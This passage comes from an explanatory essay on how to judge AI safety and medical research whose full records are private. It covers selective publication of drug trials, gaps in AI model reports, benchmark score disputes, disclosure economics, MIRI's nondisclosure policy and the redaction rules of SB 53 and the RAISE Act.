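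A weakness of the sample is that companies supplied the reports voluntarily, and the agency did not receive a full report for 62% of the trials it had wanted to assess. Wieseler and colleagues also measured only how much information was missing, not how often the missing information would have changed a trial's conclusion. The 39% is therefore a base rate for omission and does not directly measure error.

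They found that the share of trials with some public account rose from 71% for the oldest reports to more than 90% for the newest, but the public accounts of the newest trials still gave complete information on fewer than half of the outcomes. This matters for laws such as SB 53, which require companies to publish summaries, because making companies publish something doesn't ensure that they publish what an outsider would need.

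Omissions are especially misleading when they depend on the result. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, so the agency's files show what the journals left out. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the files with the journals for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. They then compared the results with those of their 2008 study of 74 trials of 12 older antidepressants.

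The FDA had judged 37 trials of the older drugs not to be positive, and only 4 of them (11%) were published in journals with results that matched the FDA's judgment. For the newer drugs, the share rose to 7 of 15 (47%). All 15 positive trials of the newer drugs were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment.

Six of the negative trials never appeared in a journal. Two others appeared together in one paper, which highlighted a positive result from their combined data. The researchers had obtained that result by using a different method to handle patients who dropped out, and they reported each trial's negative result only on the fifth page of the results section.

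Someone who read only the journals would have seen 24 of the 30 newer trials, 17 of them presented as successes. That is a success rate of 71%, but the true rate in the FDA's files was 50%. Of the 17 reported successes, 15 were genuine. A reader could generally trust a single positive paper but would have been too optimistic about the drugs as a group.

The omissions also made the drugs look more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over a placebo on a standard scale. For the older drugs, the average advantage was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. For the newer ones, it was 0.24 in the files and 0.29 in the journals, about a fifth higher, but this difference disappeared when they counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Both groups of drugs still did better than a placebo in the FDA's files.

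Sometimes the private record does reverse a conclusion. The best-known case is oseltamivir, the flu drug sold as Tamiflu. Reviewers from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, had to fight for access to the manufacturer's clinical study reports. According to Wieseler and colleagues, earlier conclusions about the drug's benefits and harms, based only on published evidence, did not hold up once information from those reports became available. Much the same happened with the antidepressant reboxetine. But few researchers go to this much trouble over a drug unless they already have doubts about it, so these two cases don't show how common such reversals are.

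### When access confirms the paper

*Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by choosing trials at random. The team drew 62 of the 292 main trials behind medicines approved in the European Union over three years, asked the companies for the data on individual patients, and obtained it for 10 trials. An analyst who had not seen the published results then redid the main analysis of each trial by following its protocol, and the team reached the original conclusion in all 10.

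The team's numbers did not always match the company's exactly. In five of the trials, the team accepted at least one result only after checking how its analysis differed from the company's. In one depression trial, it found a somewhat larger benefit than the company had reported, but judged the difference too small to matter to patients. It also found spin in the published account of one trial whose main analysis it had reproduced.

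Siebert and colleagues reported that 16% of the trials were reproduced, counting the 52 trials without data as not reproducible. Nobody had tested the other 84%, though a hurried reader might conclude that they were wrong. That figure supports criticism of how companies share data, but not of the trials themselves.

Ten successes are also too few to show that failures are rare. If a quarter of all such trials would fail a re-analysis, a random ten would still all pass about 6% of the time. The ten were not a random sample of the 62 randomly chosen trials, because companies decided which data to share, and they may be more willing to share data they know to be sound. On the other hand, the most common reason for withholding data was that a follow-up study was still running, which doesn't suggest a weak result. Data-sharing policies made less difference than one might hope, since 40 of the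 52 unavailable trials belonged to companies that had one.

An earlier survey of trials in *PLOS Medicine* and *The BMJ*, by Naudet and colleagues (2018), gave similar results. Independent re-analyses are rare. Ebrahim and colleagues (2014) found only a small number of published re-analyses, most of which involved at least some of the original researchers. Siebert and colleagues found just three re-analyses among 88 publications from three large data-sharing platforms. One contradicted the original paper, one suggested that the original had overestimated the treatment's effect, and one agreed with the original. The contradicted trial, Study 329, was already notorious for misreporting. Researchers are likely to re-analyze trials they distrust, so published re-analyses are a poor guide to ordinary trials.

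A re-analysis is also a fairly easy test to pass, because it starts from the original data. Repeating the whole study with new participants is a much harder test, and many findings in social science have failed it.

### A starting probability for AI safety research

The pressure to publish successes exists in AI safety too, so the pattern in the antidepressant trials is a reasonable guide. A company that announces a successful safeguard is probably describing a real result. But its published successes together may give far too favorable an impression, because readers don't know how many other safeguards failed.

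The medical percentages transfer less well. A drug company has to state its primary outcome in advance and knows that the regulator has the full results. Companies that test AI models mostly work without either constraint, so they have more freedom to choose what to emphasize. The direction of the bias is also harder to predict, because AI companies may have reason to understate or exaggerate a danger, whereas drug companies want their drugs to look effective. The reductions of a fifth or a third describe antidepressants, and there is no reason to expect AI results to shrink by the same amounts when someone checks the full record.

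Re-analysis is an especially poor guide when the dispute is over whether a test measured the right thing. For example, a re-analysis of Meta's hacking tests would presumably have confirmed the low scores, because the fault was in the elicitation. Claims that a model *cannot* do something are therefore more likely to be wrong than the medical evidence suggests, even if the researchers report their data perfectly.

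The table gives starting ranges for a private AI safety result when the reader knows nothing else about it. These ranges are rough judgments that draw on the medical evidence, because nobody has measured the equivalent rates for AI safety.

| Possibility | Starting range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Some detail in the summary differs from the fuller account | 15–55% | The middle half of the rates that Li and colleagues gathered |
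| The authors overstate the result in the summary | 10–30% | Obesity reviews (10%), diagnostic tests (23%), press releases (13% and 28%) |
| The same, if the result disappointed the authors | 50–60% | Drug and heart trials with non-significant primary outcomes |
| The main conclusion is wrong | 10–30% | Changed conclusions and re-analyses in medicine, raised to allow for weaker checks in AI |

The bottom of the last range is close to the rates in the medical evidence. Conclusions changed in 5% to 11% of conference abstracts in most fields, 2 of the 17 apparent successes among the newer antidepressant trials (12%) conflicted with the FDA's files, and none of the ten European re-analyses failed. The top is higher to allow for the lack of a regulator and for tests that measure the wrong thing. Starting at 40% would not be unreasonable for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, especially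 if the company had said little about its elicitation.

An objection with a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the earlier example, would raise the bottom of this range from 10% to 25% and the top from 30% to 56%. A reader with no reason to prefer either end should therefore not be confident about the verdict.

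## What AI model reports leave out

A company can mislead readers by leaving things out of a model report, even if every sentence in it is true, so readers need some idea of what a full report would contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for reports on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. The checklist's 28 criteria cover the threat a test is meant to measure, how the testers built and graded it, how they tried to draw out the model's best performance, the model's scores, human scores for comparison, and how the company interpreted the results.

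### Three reports against a checklist

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025, before the standard existed. For most tests, two analysts separately marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The three authors then settled disagreements in meetings and invited the companies' safety teams to object. The analysts gave credit for a detail withheld as sensitive if a third party had vouched for it. All three authors had helped write the standard. They accept that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their marks.

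Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so the comparison counts 23. Of these, 16 were met at least partially by at least one report, and 8 were met fully. These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, so they make the reports look better than any one of them was. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

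No report even partially met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlighted three of them: an example question from the test, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The lack of examples matters most when the test is private. Anthropic described one 33-question test as covering knowledge of biological weapons and steps in making them. A reader can't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, which are very different abilities.

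Stein-Perlman had also complained about the lack of a statement of what would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain what combination of results would have changed its verdict. OpenAI had thresholds for changing its conclusion but used them internally without publishing them, so the gap was in its report and not necessarily in its research.

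A critic who complained in 2025 that a company had not published full elicitation details was right, but all three reports left them out. The complaint is therefore almost no evidence that one company's research was worse than another's. An omission is more informative when competitors avoided it. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave human scores on a virology test, and Google DeepMind did not.

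### True scores that mislead

All three companies used some version of that test, the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question and reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as its older model o1. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

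SecureBio, which makes the test, later published and recommended a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, not just one. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format, which would have hidden the difference between them.

OpenAI did nothing improper. It named the format it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. The format may not account for the whole change, because OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. But OpenAI described the format only as "single select multiple choice," and a reader would have needed to know the test well to suspect that a harder format might show a difference between the two models. OpenAI had also changed the format of another test, ProtocolQA, and explained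 that change clearly.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it was improving but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But a critic who fills a gap in a company's report can easily introduce a new flaw. Here, the experts had taken the harder format of the virology test and Gemini the easier one, which makes Gemini look better against them than it should.

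A choice of statistics can also make a danger look smaller. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan discusses OpenAI's early study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. OpenAI divided the task into five stages, from thinking of a threat to releasing it, and tested each separately. Running more tests raises the chance of a fluke, so statisticians usually require stronger evidence from each, and OpenAI made its threshold for significance five times as strict. It then reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of a single task and that, added together, they showed a significant benefit for people who already had some expertise. OpenAI's calculation was correct for the question it chose, but most readers probably had a different question in mind.

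### Reporting practice since then

Reed and colleagues picked three of the most detailed reports available. Their impression was that reporting was becoming more detailed, but broader surveys are less encouraging.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) analyzed about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Both the developer and an outsider had reported scores for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. These figures may slightly overstate how much is missing, since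 the team gathered many results automatically and could have missed settings that a company gave elsewhere.

For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score, though that party was often not the developer. When several parties report scores, the rate of disagreement depends heavily on how one counts, so a critic could quote accurate figures that leave very different impressions. Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5% threshold in 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporter, but in 94 of 181 cases (52%) when they looked only at measurements reported by several organizations.

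*The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 22 of them, the developers compared their model with rivals using scores partly or entirely copied from other reports, where the testing conditions may have been different. Developers retested all the rivals under one setup in only eight reports, and only eight included any evaluation by a third party. The safety sections of documentation for open-weight models are often even vaguer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) criticizes developers for warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how they tested it or what failures they saw.

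*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to stricter scoring, since the team added new questions and set a higher standard for several others (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024, but not in 2025.

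The 2024 scores had risen partly because the team asked companies to submit reports. Every company that was scored in both of the first two editions published new information, on average for 16.6 of the 100 questions. Companies were therefore willing to give much of the information missing in 2023 once someone asked for it.

### Why a complete report can still be wrong

Wan and colleagues' Stanford index gave xAI 14 out of 100, joint last. In the same month, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) gave it about 80% in *AI Transparency Atlas*, among the highest scores in their study. They had three language models search public documents and vote on whether each topic was covered in detail, mentioned or absent. Safety tests and critical risks made up 45% of their marks. The Stanford index puts much more emphasis on training data, computing power and how people use the model, so a company could easily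 do well on one index and badly on the other. Neither score measures how good xAI's safety tests were.

Checklists of this kind mostly record whether a company has answered a question. The Stanford index gives credit for evaluating a model's risks before release and publishing the results, whether the evaluation was good or bad. If Meta had described its flawed hacking tests in full, including every prompt and the number of attempts, it would have earned high marks for transparency, but the test scores would still have been far too low. The detail would still have been useful, because an expert could have spotted the poor elicitation without rerunning the tests. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, describing their own completeness score as a measure of "adequacy not rigor".

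Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into its reporting. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the index team scored considerably higher. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. That is good evidence that outsiders can check a lot of what IBM does, but it doesn't mean that IBM's models are safer than those of a company in the middle of the table. A low score also doesn't mean that the underlying research is bad, as OpenAI's unpublished thresholds show.

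### When outsiders test the same models

Rerunning the tests is a better way to check whether the reported numbers are accurate. Two disputes from 2025 made many people suspicious of developers' scores. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch tested the released model the following April, the model solved about 10%.

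The two results measured different things. According to a report carried by BusinessGhana, Epoch noted that the two sets of problems might differ, since one had 180 problems and the other 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, confirmed that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. OpenAI's December score may well have been accurate, but it was for a system that was never released to the public. The problems were also unreliable. The online guide *Why the Leaderboard Lies* reports that Epoch later found errors in 42% of them and published a corrected version in June 2026.

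When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the model ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public version ranked far lower. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the model came out, later said the company had fudged the results.

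These cases are not typical. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models of 2023 to 2025 with its own runs on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and found no significant difference for any of them. Even Llama 4 Maverick's published score, 69.8%, was close to Epoch's 67%. But Epoch's margin of error was too large to rule out an exaggeration of a few points. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and six of those were slightly higher than Epoch's. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so there may be a small bias.

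A larger project, described in *How We Built This*, compared developers' scores with outside ones up to March 2026 and found that developers over-reported by about 0.2 percentage points on average. The project's own audit listed 27 problems with its method, which also can't detect whether a developer trained its model on the test questions. Still, the evidence suggests that an outsider who repeats a well-known test under similar conditions will usually get about the same score as the company published.

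Choosing which tests to publish is a more serious source of bias. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had reported, but about eight months behind on the tests CAISI had picked before seeing any results. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, where the model got 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 91%. But on PortBench, a programming test that DeepSeek had not reported and could not have trained on, DeepSeek's model got 44% and Opus 4.6 got 60%. PortBench is private, so readers have to trust CAISI about it much as they have to trust a company about its internal tests, and a US agency is not a disinterested judge of Chinese models.

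CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that the results a developer leaves out can be good as well as bad. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had published no results on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards or whether attackers could hijack it when it worked as an agent. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help write software attacks in ten tests. But none of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked, and it found that the model was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

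CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for the mathematics tests, and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it. An outsider who didn't know about the prompt might have accused Z.ai of inflating its results. When an outside score is lower than the developer's, the outsider may have been worse at eliciting the model's abilities.

A model's *harness*, the software that controls its tools and memory, can matter even more. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Many people, including The Next Web's reporters, compared the 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. The Next Web later pointed out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

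Which of Astra's scores matters more depends on what the reader wants to know. To measure progress between models, a reader needs scores from the same harness. The 99.9% score is more relevant to judging what a determined user could do with Astra, because any developer can use the features that OpenAI's harness relies on. A safety report that gave only the lower score would have understated what the model could do.

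### Which way each gap misleads

The cases fall into five kinds of gap, and most of them can bias a reader in either direction.

| Gap | When danger or progress looks too small | When it looks too large |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Z.ai published no tests of GLM-5.2's hacking ability | Z.ai published nothing on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking |
| Changed test | An easier format hid o3's lead over o1 in virology | People compared Astra and Sol in different harnesses |
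| Different model version | A company tests an early version and releases a stronger one | OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score for a stronger o3 than it released |
| Weak elicitation | Meta's hacking tests missed most of what its model could do | Rare |
| Missing comparison | Google DeepMind gave no human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro | A developer compares its new model with a rival's outdated score |

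Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look safer than it is, whether the testers were looking for a dangerous ability or trying to break a safeguard. So a critic who shows that the elicitation was weak gives readers reason to think the model is more dangerous than reported, not just to be less certain about it.

The other gaps need more thought, because a company that has run careful checks may leave them out of its report to save space or protect a secret, and readers will then underrate its research. Before deciding that a gap makes a conclusion more likely to be wrong, a reader should work out which way that gap would push the result. If a company concludes that its model is too weak to be dangerous, and it tested a stronger version than the one it released, the mismatch strengthens the conclusion.

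Outsiders can also fill some gaps themselves. Google DeepMind's report left out human scores, but Reed and colleagues found them in other people's publications, so readers could compare Gemini with experts. Nobody outside Google DeepMind could fill in the missing details of its elicitation this way.

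## What to infer from silence and redaction

When a company's report leaves out details that outsiders can't find elsewhere, many critics treat the omission as an admission that the company has something to hide. Economists have a respectable argument for this inference, but it depends on assumptions that often fail for private AI research.

### Why silence can be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. They were thinking mainly of sellers who know more about a product than their customers do, but the argument works just as well for researchers. Suppose five teams each test a safeguard, and the safeguards score 1 (useless), 2, 3, 4 and 5 (excellent). Each team wants readers to think as highly of its safeguard as possible. It can publish its score or keep quiet, but it can't lie. Readers assume that every silent team has the average score of the silent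 teams.

Suppose five teams have scores from 1 to 5, and each can publish its score or stay silent. If nobody publishes, readers assume the average, 3, for everyone. The teams with a 4 and a 5 can do better by publishing, so they do. The silent teams now average 2, so the team with a 3 publishes too. The average then falls to 1.5, and the team with a 2 publishes. Only the team with a 1 is still silent, and readers can work out its score. Economists call this *unraveling*. If it runs to the end, readers should assume the worst of any team that stays silent.

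For this to work, readers must know that every team has a score. Publishing has to be free, and readers must be able to trust what teams publish. Everyone has to agree on which scores are good. Readers also have to be suspicious enough to mark down silent teams, or mediocre teams will have no reason to publish.

In dismissing Anthropic's espionage report, djnn used an informal version of this argument. One weakness of the argument is that publishing technical details can do harm by showing attackers what investigators have noticed.

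### When publishing is costly, or there is nothing to publish

In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when publishing has a downside, such as helping a competitor. Suppose the quality of teams' safeguards is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing hurts a team as much as losing 10 points in readers' opinion. Teams above 20 then publish, and teams below 20 stay silent. A team at exactly 20 gets 20 − 10 = 10 by publishing. It also gets 10 by staying silent, because readers judge it by the average of the silent teams, which range from 0 to 20.

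Silence still lowers a reader's estimate from 50 to 10, but it no longer proves that a team is at the bottom of the scale. If the loss from publishing rises to 30 points, the dividing line moves to 60 and the silent teams average 30. Once the loss reaches 50, even the best team has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers learn nothing from silence.

Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered an audience that can't tell whether the sender has anything to disclose. Suppose publishing is free again, but only three-quarters of the teams have run the test, and the others can't prove that they haven't. Teams now publish only if they scored above about 33. Those that scored lower stay silent, and readers can't tell them apart from teams that never ran the test. Half of the silent teams have a bad result (about 17 on average) and half have no result (with an expected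 score of 50), so a reader's best estimate for a silent team is about 33.

Dye's point may explain why Z.ai published nothing about how well GLM-5.2 resists hijacking, although CAISI later found that it did fairly well. Perhaps Z.ai had never tested it. If so, readers could infer little from the silence about how well the model resists hijacking, but the lack of testing wouldn't always be excusable. A developer that releases a powerful model without testing it for dangerous abilities has been careless, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

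The assumption that everyone agrees on what counts as good news also fails for AI companies, which may want a danger to look either smaller or larger than it is.

### How people treat silence in the laboratory

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory with a game much like the example of the five teams. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Revealing the number was free, and receivers knew that the sender had seen it, so the complications that Verrecchia and Dye described were absent. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should have revealed it.

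The unraveling was incomplete. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs. For example, if receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.5, a sender with a 2 does better by keeping quiet.

Jin and colleagues found this excessive trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Readers of AI safety summaries are in much the same position, because they rarely learn what a company left out. The lesson, according to an article on the economics website VoxEU, is that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

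People in the experiment underreacted to silence, even though the game made it about as informative as it can be. This doesn't show that readers of AI research are generally too trusting, because a suspicious critic can easily overreact when silence is weak evidence.

### The same silence in two settings

Bayes' rule can show how much the setting matters. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that a private result is flawed, the top of the range suggested earlier for a wrong main conclusion. In one field, the details are harmless, and teams publish them for 60% of sound results and 10% of flawed ones. In another field, the details are hazardous, and teams publish them for only 5% of sound results and 2% of flawed ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 results in each field.

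| | Harmless details | Hazardous details |
|---|---|---|
| Sound results whose details stay private | 280 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| Flawed results whose details stay private | 270 of 300 | 294 of 300 |
| Chance of a flaw if the team is silent | 49% | 31% |
| Chance of a flaw if the team publishes | 7% | 15% |

Silence is stronger evidence of a flaw when the withheld details are harmless than when they are hazardous. Suppose a critic initially puts the chance of a flaw at 30%. If the details are harmless, and researchers would stay silent 90% of the time with a flaw and 40% of the time without one, silence has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and raises that chance to about 49%. If the details are hazardous, and the figures are 98% and 95%, the ratio is about 1.03 and the chance rises only to about 31%.

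The significance of silence depends mostly on how often sound teams are silent. Even if the flawed teams in the hazardous field never published anything, silence would raise the chance of a flaw only to 300 in 965, or about 31%, because so many sound teams are silent too. A reader should therefore estimate how often honest companies withhold information before asking why a dishonest one would.

Readers may not know whether they are looking at a field where the details are harmless or one where they are hazardous. A reader who thinks the two are equally likely, whether or not the result is flawed, should average the two fields' rates of silence. The averages are 94% for flawed results and 67.5% for sound ones, so silence raises the chance of a flaw to about 37%. The publication rates are invented, as before, but a reader can often estimate them roughly by looking at what similar teams publish.

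### MIRI's private research

One real case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California, which kept its research private and later announced how it had gone. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and control than the usual training methods. Its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

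Soares gave several reasons for keeping research private. Ideas about controlling AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and it was hard to predict which ones would. Researchers said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas wouldn't be shared. Explaining half-formed ideas also took time, and Soares doubted that many outsiders would find them useful.

These reasons hold whether research is going well or badly. The policy also covered results MIRI had not yet obtained, so it was not simply a way to hide failures one at a time. MIRI's silence was therefore much more like the hazardous case than the harmless one. It was still slight evidence that MIRI had not found anything with a large and obvious benefit to safety, because the policy allowed exceptions and MIRI might well have released such a result.

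Some outsiders suspected that MIRI had nothing worth publishing, or that its researchers were fooling themselves. Others thought secrecy made little difference, since few people had checked MIRI's work even when it was public. Soares had predicted that donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that several donors had objected to the policy or felt they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other causes.

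That fundraiser brought in about $601,000, short of its $1 million target and down from $947,000 the year before. MIRI listed eight possible causes for the fall, including lower cryptocurrency prices and a change in US tax law, and did not know how much each had mattered, so the fall does not by itself show that donors disapproved of the secrecy.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended about $7.7 million for MIRI in 2020. Together with an earlier grant, this covered roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. The money was for general support, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments, so the grant was not a specific assessment of MIRI's private research, though an outsider might have taken its size as a sign that the research was going well.

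MIRI's December 2019 fundraising appeal gave outsiders better evidence than either the silence or the donations. In it, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that the year's progress had been "slower than expected". He was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusions, although he still expected exciting results reasonably soon. Readers should expect optimism in a fundraising appeal, so this admission deserved more weight than another year without publications.

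Suppose a reader in 2018 had given such an ambitious program an 80% chance of failing, or odds of 4:1. Silence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.03, would have barely changed that estimate. If the reader thought a failing program was twice as likely as a successful one to produce an admission like Soares's, that admission would have raised the odds of failure to 8:1, or about 89%.

A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares explained that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some staff kept trying to rescue the work, and MIRI's 2024 strategy update says the institute supported it on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

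The pessimists were right about the outcome, but MIRI's silence gave them little reason for pessimism. MIRI adopted its nondisclosure policy while its leaders were still enthusiastic, so anyone who concluded in 2018 that it was hiding a failure was probably wrong. The low success rate of ambitious research was a much better reason for doubt. A research program can also fail without producing a false result, and MIRI was not retracting a discovery. Optimists who judged the private work by MIRI's public papers were also mistaken, because MIRI had warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

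Outsiders have only MIRI's word that the project failed, but that is fairly good evidence, because an organization that depends on donations has little reason to invent a failure.

### What the law requires of a redaction

A redaction is more informative than silence because it shows that something is missing. California's SB 53, in the copy held by AGORA, also requires the developer to describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published document, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A company can therefore give a vague reason if a precise one would reveal the redacted information.

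The clause applies only to published documents, as Martinez (2025) points out. Companies must also assess the risks of models they use internally, but a late change to the bill removed those assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Companies send summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, so the public doesn't see even a redacted version.

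New York's RAISE Act treats redactions in almost the same way as California's law. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer may redact on the same grounds, has the same qualified duty to describe and justify each redaction, and must keep the unredacted information for the same five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state amended its law to align it more closely with California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

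New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation, such as failing to publish a compliant document, and up to $3 million for each later one. A redaction with no permitted reason would presumably make a document non-compliant. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the penalty. The law gives private citizens no right to sue, and its redaction clause doesn't require the developer to show anyone the missing text. Outsiders have to rely on the attorney general to ask for it or on the company to let a reviewer read it.

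Both laws have a bigger gap, because they require only summaries. A company must give a reason for redacting a sentence from its summary, but it seems not to have to explain leaving the sentence out in the first place. Readers should therefore be careful not to judge visible redactions more harshly than invisible omissions, since that would encourage companies to omit information instead of redacting it.

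### What a stated reason adds

A team's reason for keeping details private is evidence that its result is sound only if teams with sound results are more likely to be able to give that reason. In the example with harmless details, 280 sound results and 270 flawed ones stayed private. Suppose the teams behind 210 of those sound results can give a specific reason that outsiders can check, such as a statute that forbids publication, but the teams behind only 90 of the flawed ones can. The chance of a flaw is 90 in 300, or 30%, among teams that give such a reason, which is the same as it was before taking their silence into account. It is 180 in 250, or 72%, among teams that don't give one.

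If every team can write "trade secret" next to a gap, seeing the phrase shouldn't move a reader's estimate of the chance from 49%. A more precise label, such as "the number of processors used in training", would at least let readers judge whether the missing passage could have changed the conclusion.

### Questions to ask about a gap

The following questions help to separate informative silence from the uninformative kind.

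- Do similar teams usually publish this? If they do, as with the human scores missing from Google DeepMind's virology results, the gap is more telling.
- What would it cost a sound team to publish it? A recipe for a pathogen is costly to reveal, but the number of tests usually isn't.
- Does the team definitely have the information? If a company mentions a test but gives no score, readers can rule out the possibility that it never ran the test.
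- Which result would the team want to hide? A company that is selling a safeguard would presumably rather hide its failures. One that wants to look responsible about a frightening new model may be less eager to publish evidence that the model is harmless.
- Did the team decide to keep quiet before it knew the result? A general rule like MIRI's is much weaker evidence of a flaw than a decision to withhold one particular score.
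- Has the team stopped publishing something it used to publish, as AI21 Labs did with its energy use? Such a change deserves an explanation, although a new policy or a new lawyer might be all there is to it.
- Has anyone asked? As the Stanford index found, companies will often disclose more on request. Silence after a direct question that would be cheap and safe to answer is much more suspicious than silence when nobody has asked.

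## How much weight a critic deserves

A critic who calls private research unsound is in effect predicting that anyone who saw the records or repeated the work would find problems. Hardly anyone has checked how accurate such predictions are in AI safety, because the records usually stay private. Social scientists have checked similar predictions in their own field by asking people which published findings would replicate and then repeating the studies.

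### Predicting which findings hold up

The largest recent replication effort is SCORE, a program funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. As part of it, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) tested 274 positive findings from 164 papers against evidence that the original researchers had not used. It found a statistically significant result in the same direction for 151 of them, or 55.1%. Some papers supplied several findings, and if every paper counts equally, the rate is 49.3%. Small samples don't explain most of the failures, since the typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect of the original size. The effects were much smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

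A critic who dismissed all of these papers would therefore have been right about half the time and might have seemed insightful, even though dismissing them all takes no skill.

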